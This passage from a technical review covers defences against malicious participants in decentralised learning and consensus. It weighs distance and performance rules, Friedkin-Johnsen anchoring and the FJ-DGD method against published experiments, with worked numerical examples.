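Performance rules, by contrast, fail because an agent can measure a model's loss only on its own data, which may be too few or unrepresentative. If a model is right 90% of the time, an agent's estimate of its accuracy has a standard error of 3 percentage points with 100 test images and 0.3 points with 10,000. The agent with 100 images needs help more but is less able to tell which models would help. An agent that has only images of the digits 0 to 4 can't test a model on 5 to 9, so an attacker could send it a model that recognises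 the first five digits perfectly and confuses the rest.

For performance rules, Raynal and Troncoso describe success in the two games as proportional, but their proof sketch supports only the looser claim that both depend on how well the agent's data represent the whole distribution. For distance rules, the theorem rules out only perfect judgement. It does not establish how much damage an imperfect rule allows, and the guarantees in the previous section show that this damage can be limited.

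### What the experiments found

To test distance rules, Raynal and Troncoso trained 18 honest and two malicious participants on handwritten digits for 50 rounds. They tested clipping around each agent's own model in a fully linked network. They also tested a version of Krum and a limit on the length of updates, which are both rules for systems with a server. The attackers tried to set every parameter in the honest models to zero by sending the negative of everyone else's updates, which requires seeing those updates first.

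When participants had different kinds of data, none of the rules let them learn, and their models moved towards the attackers' target. With similar data they did learn, but their models still moved towards it, more slowly. With clipping, the radius controlled both speeds:

| Clipping radius | Learning without an attack | Progress of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None within 50 rounds | Very slow |
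| 1 | Partial | Partial |
| 5 | Fast | Nearly complete within 50 rounds |

They also let each agent set its radius from its distances to its neighbours, and attackers using dissensus then almost tripled the radius. But the formula in this test counted all neighbours, whereas the practical rule of He and colleagues leaves out the farthest ones. The result therefore probably overstates how easily an attacker can manipulate that rule.

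Two further tests followed published applications. In one, ten participants, two of them malicious, learned to predict diabetes. The honest models had an error rate of 32%, which matched the best rate in the original work. They achieved this only because they predicted "no diabetes" for every patient, and most patients in the test data did not have it. In the other, one malicious car out of eleven disrupted a model that predicts steering angles. With the two server rules the model always predicted straight ahead, and with clipping it turned far too little. The steering error was about 0.25, compared with 0.107 in the original work. Raynal and Troncoso trained for 300 rounds instead of 3,000, so the attack may not explain the whole difference.

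An experiment on two performance rules measured how well one participant out of ten judged the others' updates as its own data grew. One rule, like UBAR, rejects models with a higher loss than the participant's own. The other rejects the updates that raise the error rate most. An update counted as harmful if it failed the same test on the complete set of digits. With 10% of the training data, a typical share among ten participants, the participant accepted 31.5% of the harmful updates under the loss rule and 36.9% under the error-rate rule. When it had data for only two of the ten digits, half of the updates it accepted were harmful. As the participant got more data, it judged updates better, but its learning potential shrank.

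All ten participants were honest in this test, so the harmful updates were accidental. A deliberate attacker could probably get more harmful updates accepted. On the other hand, the error rates count a slightly harmful update the same as one that ruins the model, though accepting the first matters little. The experiment supports the claim that agents with little data judge badly, but it doesn't measure how much their mistakes harm their models.

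### Ways around the conflict

Repeated observation helps only if each round brings new evidence, as the radio signal does. Rerunning a loss test on the same data brings none, because a model that looks good on the digits 0 to 4 will look good on them every time. Past behaviour is also a weak guide to future behaviour. Guo and colleagues point out that an attacker can behave well until the last few rounds and then send false parameters.

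Trusted agents help more. According to *How Physicality Enables Trust*, the opinions of a few trusted neighbours let an agent work out faster whom else to trust. A trusted agent with representative data could also test models for agents that lack such data. Raynal and Troncoso examined this approach using a server to test the models, and it worked well once the server's test data represented the whole task. But with such data, the server could have trained a good model itself and sent it to everyone, so the others' contributions were hardly needed. Trust based on the radio channel avoids this problem because it requires no knowledge of the task.

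The most common answer is to assume an honest majority, and the theorem for distance rules deals with this answer least convincingly. The theorem assumes that an agent has only the knowledge in its own data, but an agent that takes a median also uses its neighbours' knowledge. If most neighbours are honest and have similar data, the agent can recognise an outlier without being able to solve the task alone, as the 150-agent tests showed. This fails when honest agents' data differ, because the majority may then outvote an honest agent that knows something the others don't.

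Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to relax this requirement in *Adaptive Decentralized Federated Learning for Robust Optimization*. They object that existing methods need either many normal neighbours around each agent or prior knowledge of reliable ones. Their method gives agents with suspicious gradients a smaller learning rate (the step size α), so that those agents' data count for less, but it excludes nobody. Honest agents may have different mixes of cases, as long as the same case has the same answer everywhere. Hospitals with different patients could meet this condition, but firms whose machines wear out at different rates could not.

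The result is asymptotically as accurate as one from the normal agents alone under further conditions, including that fewer than half of the agents have corrupted data and that these data differ detectably from normal data. This matters most for small groups whose members each have a lot of data. If one hospital in ten has corrupted records, collecting more records reduces the random error in the shared model but not the bias from that hospital. Wu and colleagues' theory assumes that every agent follows the protocol even if its data are bad, so it covers mislabelled images or a stuck sensor, but not a malicious agent that ignores the smaller learning rate.

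## Anchoring each agent to its own observation

Most of the defences so far treat some messages differently from others, which requires extra information, such as the number of attackers, a radio signal or a majority with similar data. An agent can also protect itself without judging which neighbours to trust, by relying less on all of them. Ballotta, Como and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization*, proposed mixing a fixed share of each agent's original observation into every update. They developed the idea in *Can Competition Outperform Collaboration?* (online 2023, in print 2024). Both papers deal with averaging, where each agent observes one number and tries to compute the mean of all the honest agents' observations.

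### The update rule

Agent i starts at its own observation θᵢ and in each round moves to

xᵢ(k+1) = λθᵢ + (1 − λ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ(k).

The sum runs over the agent's neighbours, and the anchoring weight λ here applies to the agent's original observation. Ballotta and colleagues call λ = 0, where agents only average, "full collaboration", and λ = 1, where agents never move from their original observations, "full competition". "Competition" is slightly misleading, since no agent gains from another's loss. It means only that an agent holds on to its own observation instead of following its neighbours.

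Suppose the nine honest agents in the ten-agent example use λ = 0.5 while the tenth keeps reporting 3. In the first round, the neighbours of the agent at −1.5 average 0.5, so that agent moves halfway there, to −0.5. The agent at 1.5 moves to 0.83. The honest agents' mean rises from 0 to 0.17, then to 0.24 in the second round. After five rounds it is within 0.01 of 0.3, and it stays there however long the attacker continues.

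Under plain averaging, the agents still moved to 3 when they kept half of their current values, only later. Anchoring them to their original observations permanently limits how far they move, because those observations date from before the first exchange and no message can change them.

The rule comes from the study of how people influence one another. In DeGroot's model, people repeatedly average their opinions with those of others, which is the same process as gossip. Friedkin and Johnsen's model (1990) adds a lasting attachment to one's first opinion, so people can keep talking and still disagree. Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues (2024), in *Friedkin-Johnsen Model With Diminishing Competition*, note that engineers have made little use of this model because it describes prejudice and disagreement, while they usually want agents to cooperate. In the social model λ describes how stubborn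 people are, but a designer chooses its value when using the rule as a defence.

The same update follows from giving each agent two aims. Agent i tries to minimise

λ(xᵢ − θᵢ)² + (1 − λ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)².

The first term penalises the distance between an agent's value and its own observation, and the second penalises the distance between its value and those of its neighbours. If the agent takes its neighbours' current values as given, the update computes the value that exactly minimises the sum of the two terms. Because both penalties are squared, anchoring reduces an attacker's influence but does not cap it, whereas the absolute-value penalty of Peng, Li and Ling does.

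### Deception and disagreement

The attacker's remaining influence follows from a short calculation. Once the honest agents have settled, their mean m satisfies m = (1 − λ)(8m + 3)/9, because each of them hears eight honest agents and the attacker, and their observations average 0. Solving for m gives

m = 3 × (1 − λ)/(1 + 8λ).

When R honest agents and one attacker are all linked to each other, the attacker's weight in the honest agents' mean is (1 − λ)/(1 + λ(R − 1)). For R = 9, this weight falls from 1 at λ = 0 to 0.5 at λ = 0.1.

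Anchoring also prevents the honest agents from fully agreeing. Each one's final distance from the honest mean is 9λ/(10 − λ) times its original distance. The total squared error of the nine honest agents, measured from the correct value of 0, is therefore the sum of two parts, one from deception, which moves the honest mean, and one from the agents' remaining disagreement.

| λ | Attacker's weight | Honest mean | Error from deception | Error from disagreement | Total squared error |
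|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 81 | 0 | 81 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 20.2 | 0.1 | 20.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 7.7 | 0.3 | 8.0 |
| 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The total is smallest near λ = 0.46. At that setting, each honest agent's final value gives a weight of about 48% to its own observation, 5% to that of each of the other eight honest agents, and 12% to the attacker's report. The ideal weights would be 11% for each honest observation and zero for the attacker's report.

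Seven of the nine honest agents end closer to 0 than they would alone. The other two, which observed 0 and 0.5, end slightly farther away, at about 0.35 and 0.56. Their own observations were already good, but they had no way to detect this.

Ballotta and colleagues divide the error in a similar way, using a measure from opinion research called social power. An agent's social power is the influence of its starting value on every agent's final value. One part of the error, deception, depends on the misbehaving agent's social power, which never increases as λ rises and reaches zero at λ = 1. The other part measures how far the honest agents are from having equal influence. It is large at both extremes, because at λ = 0 the attacker's value replaces all the honest observations, and at λ = 1 each honest agent influences only itself. In the ten-agent example, this part is zero at λ = 0 only because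 the honest observations happen to average exactly 0.

With anchoring, adding honest agents permanently reduces the attacker's influence, whereas under plain averaging it only delayed the attacker. If all agents are linked and the number of honest agents rises from nine to 99, the attacker's weight at λ = 0.1 falls from 0.5 to 0.08. If the honest agents' observations have the same mean and spread as before, the best λ falls to about 0.16. The total squared error is then about 4.8, compared with 99 if the agents did not collaborate.

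### Why the best setting is a compromise

Ballotta and colleagues prove that the best λ often lies strictly between 0 and 1 in other networks too. In their model, the observations and the misbehaviour are random. Misbehaving agents ignore their neighbours and send their own observations with the bias and noise described earlier, both of which average zero. The best λ minimises the honest agents' expected squared distance from their true mean.

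The theorem holds if the agents' observations are uncorrelated. It also holds for correlated observations if the mixing weights are symmetric and the misbehaviour is disruptive enough compared with the correlations. The requirement on disruption makes sense because a misbehaving agent's observation can itself be informative. If all the agents measured almost the same thing and the bias were small, copying a stubborn agent would do the others little harm.

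The ten-agent example shows why neither extreme is best. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.99 reduces the error from disagreement by about 0.2 and increases the error from deception by only 0.0001. The reduction is roughly proportional to the change in λ, while the increase is proportional to its square, so the first small step away from isolation always lowers the total error. At the other end, raising λ from 0 to 0.01 cuts the total error from 81 to about 68.

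Some anchoring helps even when the misbehaving agent adds no bias or noise. Suppose the tenth agent measured correctly but keeps repeating its observation and ignores everyone else. Under plain averaging, the other nine all end at this one observation and lose the benefit of having ten. If observations are independent with variance 1, the expected total error for the nine is 10 with plain averaging, 8 in isolation and about 1.03 at the best λ (about 0.28).

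In their 2022 paper, Ballotta and colleagues also calculate when isolation beats full collaboration. With R honest agents, M misbehaving agents and biases of variance d, the expected error is R − 1 in isolation and R(1 + d)/M + 1 under plain averaging. Isolation is better if

d > M(1 − 2/R) − 1.

With a single misbehaving agent, the right side is negative, so isolation is always better. With ten misbehaving agents and 90 honest ones, isolation is better only if d exceeds about 8.8. More attackers seem to do less harm here because their independent biases partly cancel. Colluding attackers could all send the same bias, and then their biases would not cancel.

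The formula also assumes that, under plain averaging, all the honest agents end at the average of the misbehaving agents' values. This is true if there is only one misbehaving agent or the network is fully linked. In other cases the honest agents may settle at different values, as on the line with its ends fixed at 0 and 9, so the threshold is only approximate. The proof of the main theorem makes the same assumption, but when observations are uncorrelated the theorem's conclusion holds without it, because the conclusion depends only on whether each agent's influence rises or falls as λ increases from 0.

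### Stronger attacks leave less to gain

In the same model, the expected error rises with the strength of the bias and the noise at every λ below 1. The λ that minimises the error also rises, and it tends to 1 as the attack becomes extremely strong. Ballotta and colleagues could not prove that the error always has only one minimum, but it did in every case they computed.

The ten-agent example shows how little remains of collaboration under a strong attack:

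| Attacker's report | Best λ | Total error at the best λ | Total error in isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.46 | 2.8 | 9 |
| 30 | 0.93 | 8.2 | 9 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 8.99 | 9 |

Collaborating removes more than two thirds of the error that the agents would have alone when the report is 3, but only about a thousandth when the report is 300, even if the agents know the best λ exactly.

Misjudging λ somewhat does little harm if the attack has the expected size. With a report of 3, any λ between 0.35 and 0.6 keeps the total error below 3.4. Setting λ far too low is much worse than setting it far too high. A λ of 0.1 gives an error of 20.3, whereas no λ above 0.46 gives more than 9, the error in isolation. An agent that is unsure about the attack should therefore err towards a higher λ.

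### A bad instrument calls for a different response

Anchoring is effective against agents that ignore the others. It can be harmful if a misleading agent follows the algorithm, as an honest agent with a faulty instrument does. Ballotta and colleagues prove that in this case plain averaging gives a smaller expected error than anchoring with any λ above 0.

Suppose the tenth agent should have observed 0, but its instrument reads 3 units too high, and it then follows the same rule as the others. Under plain averaging, all ten agents end at 0.3, and their squared errors add up to 0.9. Anchoring with λ = 0.46 raises that total to 4.1. Averaging reduces the mistake to a tenth of its size, whereas anchoring keeps the faulty agent close to its wrong reading and leaves the other nine farther apart. The total for those nine alone rises from 0.81 to 1.95.

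The result depends on counting the faulty agent's error. That is reasonable if the agent is honest, because it also needs a good answer, but not if it is malicious. If a malicious agent claims an observation of 30 and otherwise follows the algorithm, the nine honest agents have a total error of 81 under plain averaging and about 28 with λ = 0.46. No test of behaviour can detect this attack, but anchoring still reduces its effect.

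Agents who don't know why a message is misleading therefore can't choose λ with confidence. A value suited to countering a stubborn agent reduces accuracy when the problem is a bad instrument. It also reduces accuracy when nothing is wrong, because honest agents with a constant λ above 0 never fully agree unless they agreed from the start.

### Simulations on sparse networks

In numerical tests published between 2022 and 2024, Ballotta and colleagues found that a small anchoring weight λ was often enough, with the best value between 0.1 and 0.2 in many cases. They calculated the expected error for networks of about 100 agents, each with three neighbours in most tests. With one misbehaving agent, the best λ in the 2022 paper was about 0.3, even when the variance of the bias was 100 times that of the honest observations.

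These values are lower than the 0.46 of the ten-agent example mainly because there are many more honest agents for each attacker. With 99 honest agents, the same formula gave 0.16. The values here are also averages over random biases, and they minimise the error of the whole network, so they may not protect the attacker's immediate neighbours well.

The position of the misbehaving agents also matters. When Ballotta and colleagues placed up to ten of them in different parts of the network, the best λ stayed fairly low. It rose faster when the researchers attached these agents in pairs to the same honest agents. An honest agent with two misbehaving neighbours needs a high λ to keep its own error small, and because everyone uses the same λ, agents far from any attacker must also collaborate less.

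They then compared anchoring with plain averaging and two other defences, W-MSR and SABA (the Secure Accepting and Broadcasting Algorithm). W-MSR discards the most extreme values. In SABA, each agent stores all the values it has received and uses a vote to decide what to accept. Every test had 100 agents. The honest observations had a variance of 0.1, so most lay within about 0.6 of zero, while each misbehaving agent had a bias between 2 and 6.

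The published version describes three networks:

- Each agent has four neighbours, and six agents misbehave.
- Links are random, with about four neighbours per agent on average, and ten agents misbehave.
- Agents have random positions in a square with sides of length 1 and are linked if they are at most 0.25 apart, and 20 agents misbehave.

Anchoring gave the honest agents the lowest final cost in all three. In an extended version, Ballotta and colleagues report the same result for five more networks, with two to 20 misbehaving agents.

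W-MSR has no guarantee in the networks used for this comparison. In the four-neighbour network, each honest agent discarded the highest and lowest values it received, but some honest agents had two misbehaving neighbours. Discarding more would not have helped, because the agents would then have kept their starting values, according to Ballotta and colleagues. SABA also needs a minimum level of network robustness that these sparse networks lack. The tests show that anchoring can work where there are too few links to filter safely, which was the reason for proposing it, but not that it is generally more accurate.

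In the fully linked ten-agent network, however, W-MSR does better than anchoring. The honest agents settle at 0.19 with a total squared error of about 0.32, compared with 2.8 for anchoring at its best. W-MSR gives the same result if the attacker reports 300. Filtering is therefore the better choice if the network has enough links and the agents have a good estimate of the number of attackers.

Anchoring also had an advantage because, for each network, the researchers chose the λ that minimised the expected error in their own model of the attack. This calculation requires knowing the misbehaving agents' locations and the strength of their biases, which real agents would not know. However, the model assumed biases of random sign with a mean square of 5, while the simulated biases were all positive and had squares between 4 and 36. Anchoring did well even though the model mostly underestimated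 the attack, which supports the claim that λ need not be exactly right.

### An attacker that chooses its own message

The misbehaving agents in these tests did not look for the most harmful message or react to the honest agents. Ballotta and colleagues leave intelligent attackers to future work, so neither the theorem nor the simulations cover Byzantine agents.

Such an agent can easily defeat anchoring by reporting a larger number. At λ = 0.5, its weight in the honest mean is 0.1, so a report of 3 moves the mean by 0.3 and a report of 300 moves it by 30. With the report of 300, the total squared error is about 8,100, compared with 9 in isolation. Anchoring is therefore not a robust aggregation rule, because even one false input can have an unlimited effect. If the attacker can report any number and chooses it after learning λ, only λ = 1 limits the damage. In the theorem, the best λ is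 below 1 because the strength of the attack doesn't depend on the λ that the agents choose.

The lack of a cap matters less against attackers whose messages stay within the honest range, where trimming and clipping do little. Anchoring reduces the influence of every message by the same proportion, whether or not it looks suspicious. If the tenth agent keeps reporting 1, as two honest agents did at the start, plain averaging brings everyone to 1, but with λ = 0.46 the honest mean moves only to 0.12.

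This suggests combining anchoring with a limit on what agents accept. Suppose they know that every genuine observation lies between −2 and 2, and they replace any value outside that range with the nearest limit. A report of 300 then counts as 2. If the attacker must send everyone the same value, the best λ against its strongest possible message is about 0.38, and the total error is at most about 2.0. Plain averaging with the same limit would give 36. The limit makes it safe to collaborate at λ = 0.38 without knowing the attacker's plan, but the agents must know how much honest observations can differ. An attacker that can send different values to different neighbours could push the error above 2.0.

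### Letting the anchor fade

A constant λ protects the agents but leaves them in permanent disagreement. Later work tries to avoid this by starting with a high λ and reducing it over time. Ballotta and colleagues replace λ with a value λ(k) that changes from round to round. They prove that, without an attacker, agents that start with different values reach the same consensus as under plain averaging if and only if λ(k) tends to 0.

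Fading λ slows the agents' approach to consensus. With λ(k) = 1/(k+1), the bound on their distance from consensus shrinks in proportion to 1/k instead of geometrically, so making it ten times smaller takes about ten times as many rounds. A λ that fades faster causes less delay but protects the agents for less time.

A fading anchor alone gives no lasting protection from a stubborn agent. As λ(k) approaches 0, the attacker's weight in the ten-agent example returns to 1. With λ(k) = 1/(k+1), the honest agents' mean is about 2.7 after 100 rounds and continues towards 3. The agents must use the time they gain to work out which agents to trust.

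*The Role of Confidence for Trust-based Resilient Consensus (Extended Version)* (Ballotta and Yemini, 2024) combines a fading anchor with trust values from the radio signal. Each agent keeps a running total of how far each neighbour's trust values lie above or below 0.5, and averages only with neighbours whose total is not negative. The agent stays close to its own observation while it has few trust values and often misjudges its neighbours, then relies more on the neighbours it trusts as its judgements improve.

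How fast λ should fade depends on how informative the trust values are. If honest neighbours' trust values average 0.6, the proof shows that the probability of misjudging such a neighbour after t rounds is at most e^(−0.02t), which falls below 1% after about 230 rounds. Ballotta and Yemini conclude that λ should fade at a rate that matches the time agents need to classify their neighbours. If it fades too soon, agents let in false values that permanently shift the consensus.

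With informative trust values, the honest agents eventually classify all their neighbours correctly and reach consensus with probability 1, though not necessarily on their true mean. *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) proves that they reach consensus for any λ(k) that tends to 0. However, how λ(k) fades affects how fast the agents agree and how far from the mean they end up.

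All agents need to reduce λ on the same schedule. Ballotta and colleagues show that if agents use different schedules, they may miss the plain-averaging consensus even when every agent is honest and every λ tends to 0. An agent whose λ stays high after the others have reduced theirs temporarily acts like a stubborn agent and draws them towards its own observation. A company that programs a team of robots can easily set a common schedule, but the researchers consider this impractical for a large power plant that several independent parties manage.

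## Anchoring in model training

In pure averaging, an agent's anchor is the number it observed before the first exchange. An agent training a model has no such starting value, because it still has to compute the model that best fits its data. Ballotta and colleagues (2025) therefore have each agent train a second model, on its own data alone, as its anchor. They call the method FJ-DGD, after the Friedkin-Johnsen model and distributed gradient descent.

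### Two ways to mix in a local model

An agent could finish its local model first and then add a share λ of it to every collaborative update. But all the agents would have to wait for the slowest one and then start together. In FJ-DGD they train the local model, y, alongside the collaborative one. Both start from the same parameters, and y follows plain gradient descent:

y(k+1) = y(k) − α∇f(y(k)).

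No neighbour's message enters this formula, so an attacker cannot affect y. The method has two versions, which differ in where the agent mixes y in. In FJ-DGD-1, it mixes y into the model that it exchanges with its neighbours:

x(k+1) = λy(k+1) + (1 − λ)(Wx(k) − α∇f(x(k))).

In FJ-DGD-2, the agent keeps a third set of parameters, z, which follows ordinary decentralised gradient descent. It sends z to its neighbours and mixes y and z only to get the model x that it uses itself:

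z(k+1) = Wz(k) − α∇f(z(k)),

x(k+1) = λy(k+1) + (1 − λ)z(k+1).

Agent A from the first section started with a model of 2.0. It moved to 1.9 when it trained alone and to 3.45 when it collaborated. With λ = 0.5, both versions give it a model of 2.675 after the first round. In the next round, A sends its neighbours 2.675 under FJ-DGD-1 and 3.45 under FJ-DGD-2.

With either version, an agent computes two gradients per round instead of one but sends no more data. FJ-DGD-1 needs two thirds as much memory as the other version, which matters when the model is large relative to the device's memory.

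If the loss is convex, mixing the two models is safe, because the loss of x on any data is at most λ times the loss of y plus (1 − λ) times the loss of z. So x does well whenever both y and z do.

### How far a false message travels

Under FJ-DGD-2, false messages spread through the agents' collaborative models, z, as they do under ordinary decentralised gradient descent. Anchoring only reduces their effect on the model that each agent finally uses. Under FJ-DGD-1, the agents pass on blended models, so the effect of a false message is multiplied by 1 − λ at every link. If a false message would shift the model of an agent three links away by 1 without anchoring, then with λ = 0.5 it shifts that model by 0.5 under FJ-DGD-2 and by 0.125 under FJ-DGD-1.

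To see how much this can matter, suppose that in the ten-agent example the nine honest agents have the losses ½(x − θ)², the step size is 0.1 and the tenth agent reports 3 in every round. The errors below are the honest agents' total squared distances from 0, the best shared value.

| λ | Honest mean, FJ-DGD-1 | Honest mean, FJ-DGD-2 | Total error, FJ-DGD-1 | Total error, FJ-DGD-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
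| 0 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.61 | 1.18 | 4.1 | 13.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.79 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

At its best λ, about 0.43, FJ-DGD-1 removes more than two thirds of the error that the agents would have alone. FJ-DGD-2 removes only about a quarter and needs a λ of about 0.72 to do so.

However, blending at every link also weakens honest information. This probably explains why FJ-DGD-2 had a mean global accuracy 6% to 16% higher than FJ-DGD-1 when Ballotta and colleagues trained ten agents without attackers in a ring, where some agents are five links apart. The two versions did almost equally well on a simpler task in which each agent had four neighbours.

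Ballotta and colleagues chose FJ-DGD-2 for all their tests with attackers because it had done better in the tests without attackers. The example suggests that this may have been the wrong choice for resilience, at least against an attacker that always pushes in the same direction.

### Convergence and the remaining error

The theorems cover FJ-DGD-2 and require strongly convex losses. The curvature of each loss must be at least μ and at most L, both positive. For the losses ½(x − θ)², μ and L are both 1.

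If every agent is honest, the agents converge to λx* + (1 − λ)x̄, where x* denotes the models that best fit each agent's own data and x̄ denotes the models that ordinary decentralised gradient descent would converge to. In the first section's example, the best-fitting models for the two agents were 1 and 5, and the agents settled at 2.82 and 3.18. With λ = 0.5, they settle at 1.91 and 4.09.

The agents approach these values at a geometric rate, with a factor per round of

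ζ = max{|1 − αμ|, |1 − αL|, |ω − αL|},

where ω is the smallest eigenvalue of W. The step size has to be small enough to keep ζ below 1. The anchoring weight does not appear in the formula, so a designer can choose λ without slowing the training.

For the case with attackers, Ballotta and colleagues assume that each malicious agent adds an error to the parameters it would otherwise send, and that the combined size of these errors never exceeds τ. They prove that the agents end up no farther from λx* + (1 − λ)x̄ than

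(1 − λ)τ/(1 − ζ).

In the ten-agent example, ζ is 0.9. Suppose the tenth agent started at 0 and its data fitted 0 best, but it sends 3 in every round. Its messages then differ from honest ones by at most 3, so τ = 3 and the radius, which is a combined distance for all ten agents, is 30 × (1 − λ). Without anchoring, the radius is 30 and the honest agents' actual combined shift is about 4.7. At λ = 0.5, the radius is 15 and the shift is about 2.4. The radius is therefore a loose bound here, about six times the actual shift, but both fall in proportion to 1 − λ.

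When the step size is small, ζ is 1 − αμ and the radius becomes (1 − λ)τ/(αμ). Halving the step size then doubles the radius, which fits the earlier finding that smaller steps help a stubborn attacker.

The theorem also bounds the error in every round, but this bound does not hold as stated. It implies that agents who start at their final values stay there if nobody attacks. But if the two agents above start at their final values of 1.91 and 4.09, they first move to 2.36 and 3.64, because y and z have not yet reached their final values. The radius still holds, since it follows from bounding the errors of y and z separately.

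### What the bound leaves out

The radius shrinks as λ grows, but the centre moves towards each agent's own best model. At λ = 1 the radius is zero only because every agent ends up with the model it could have trained alone, which may be poor.

Bounding the distance to the best shared model requires adding the distance from that model to the centre. The sum of the two bounds is linear in λ, so it is smallest at either full collaboration or isolation, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer partial collaboration. In the ten-agent example, the best λ lies in between because the attacker shifts all the honest agents together while anchoring moves them apart, so the squares of the two effects add. The triangle inequality used in the proof cannot capture this.

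The centre also depends on the malicious agents' losses, because x̄ is the result of training with every agent in the network. Ballotta and colleagues define the goal of resilience as minimising the total loss of the honest agents only, but they measure the error from x̄. If the tenth agent claims an observation of 30 and otherwise follows the algorithm, it never deviates, so τ and the radius are both zero. Yet the honest agents' collaborative models settle around 2.75, and with λ = 0.5 the models they use settle around 1.38 instead of 0.

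The bound depends on the limit on τ. Ballotta and colleagues consider this limit harmless because honest agents could easily notice unusually large parameters and exclude the agent that sent them. But FJ-DGD contains no such check, so the damage grows in proportion to the attacker's deviation, as in pure averaging. To enforce the limit, the agents would need a filter or a clipping rule.

### One mechanism for two purposes

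Ballotta and colleagues present FJ-DGD as a way to achieve both personalisation and resilience, which they see as related. Personalisation requires an agent to guard against neighbours whose data differ from its own, and resilience requires it to guard against neighbours that may be malicious. In both cases, the agent can protect its learning by relying less on other agents.

Ballotta and colleagues cite work from before FJ-DGD that used personalisation to resist attacks on models in systems with a server. For the decentralised setting, *Robust P2P Personalized Learning*, which also predates FJ-DGD, presents CDPL (Contribution Driven P2P Learning), an algorithm that trains personalised models across similar agents and is designed to withstand Byzantine ones.

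Ballotta and colleagues claim that FJ-DGD is, to their knowledge, the first method for personalised decentralised learning that avoids a computationally demanding reformulation of the problem. In a common method for systems with a server, each agent repeatedly solves a small optimisation problem that balances its own loss against the distance from the shared model. FJ-DGD replaces this with a weighted average. How new this is depends on what counts as computationally demanding, since *DJAM* (2018) had already presented a decentralised algorithm for agents that compromise between agreeing with their neighbours and minimising a personal loss.

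The first test of personalisation used the ring of ten agents mentioned above, with no attackers. Each agent had 450 training cases and 50 test cases for a two-class task, and the data differed between agents. With λ = 0.75, mean local accuracy was 93%, compared with 92.6% for agents that trained alone. The ten agents had 500 test cases in total, so the difference is about two cases.

Both of these figures are lower than the 97.4% that ordinary decentralised gradient descent had reached on the same kind of generated data in the comparison with exact diffusion. Different random data could explain this, but if so, a difference of 0.4 points means very little.

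The result for the worst-served agent is more convincing. Its local accuracy was lowest under full collaboration, somewhat higher when all agents trained alone, and higher still at every intermediate λ tested. Ballotta and colleagues suggest that agents with similar data help one another.

In a second test, they gradually increased the differences between the agents' data while keeping λ at 0.5. As the differences grew, full collaboration gave some agents very poor local models. Agents that trained alone kept their local accuracy but did worse on the others' data. FJ-DGD's global accuracy fell between the two, and its local accuracy was much better than that of full collaboration.

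Models between full agreement and isolation can also arise without anchoring. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Topology Compatibility Enables Personalization in Decentralized Learning*, study networks in which some agents could swap places without changing either the pattern of links or the agents' losses. These interchangeable agents end up with models that follow the same distribution, while other groups keep different ones. Xu and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, this gives a lower average error than either training alone or using the best single shared model. This supports the idea that partial agreement can be best for honest agents, but the study concerns differences in data and does not address attackers.

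Personalisation and resilience rely on the same mechanism but may call for different values of λ, because personalisation aims at local accuracy, while Ballotta and colleagues judge resilience by global accuracy. An agent that has images of only five digits can choose a high λ if it will only encounter those five. If it has to recognise all ten, it must learn the other five from its neighbours, so a high λ lowers its accuracy even though it also keeps attackers out.

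### Tests with malicious agents

To test resilience, Ballotta and colleagues used 100 agents, linked as they were in the square network of the averaging tests. The agents learned to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of images, using a logistic classifier with 7,840 parameters. The classifier's loss is convex and includes a penalty on large parameters, so it meets the theorems' conditions.

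Each agent received 554 images and set aside 111 for testing. In the easiest of three settings, the agents had images of all ten digits. The researchers removed two randomly chosen digits from each agent's data in the second setting and five in the third. This also reduced the number of images, by about half when five digits were removed, so the settings differ in the amount of data as well as in heterogeneity.

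Without attackers, full collaboration gave the best global accuracy in all three settings, followed by FJ-DGD-2 with λ = 0.5 and then training alone. Ten randomly chosen agents then became malicious, training normally but adding random noise to the parameters they sent. The variance of the noise for each parameter was proportional to that parameter's size, up to a fixed limit.

The noise in this attack was large, although Ballotta and colleagues call the attack stealthy. In the setting with all ten digits, the noise's variance was five times the size of the parameter, capped at 5. A parameter of 0.02 would therefore receive noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32, or 16 times the parameter's size. The noise had a mean of zero and was redrawn every round, so part of it cancelled out over time.

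The table compares intermediate values of λ with the two extremes, full collaboration (λ = 0) and isolation (λ = 1).

| Digits missing per agent | Rounds | Global accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | Partial collaboration beat both extremes |
| Two | 1,000, with early stopping | λ = 0.25 beat both; 0.5 and 0.75 were about as good as isolation |
| Five | 1,000, with early stopping | λ = 0.25 beat both clearly; 0.5 and 0.75 were slightly better than isolation |

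Even a small λ helped a lot. With two digits missing, the loss under full collaboration rose steadily during training. With λ = 0.25, the global loss rose at first but began to fall after about 100 rounds. After 1,000 rounds with early stopping, some agents at this setting recognised more than 80% of all digits.

These results agree with the theory for averaging, where the best λ also lay between the extremes. They give the best value only roughly, because the intermediate values that Ballotta and colleagues discuss are far apart. The error bars show how much the agents differed from one another, not how much the results would vary with other attackers, networks or data.

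According to the paper's introduction, FJ-DGD improves the accuracy of decentralised gradient descent by "up to 78%" under attack. "Up to" implies that this was the best case, but the introduction does not specify the setting or whether the gain is relative or in percentage points. A relative gain would mean, for example, a rise from 45% to 80%. A gain of 78 points would require accuracy under full collaboration to be 22% or less, so the relative reading is more plausible.

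### The role of early stopping

The results after 1,000 rounds depend on early stopping, which Ballotta and colleagues added because several agents overfitted their own training images when λ was 0.25 or 0.5 and attackers were present. This had not happened without attackers. Each honest agent tracked its accuracy on its own training images, averaged over the last 20 rounds. If this average did not reach a new high for more than 20 rounds, the agent returned to its best parameters and stopped training. The researchers found the number 20 by trial and error.

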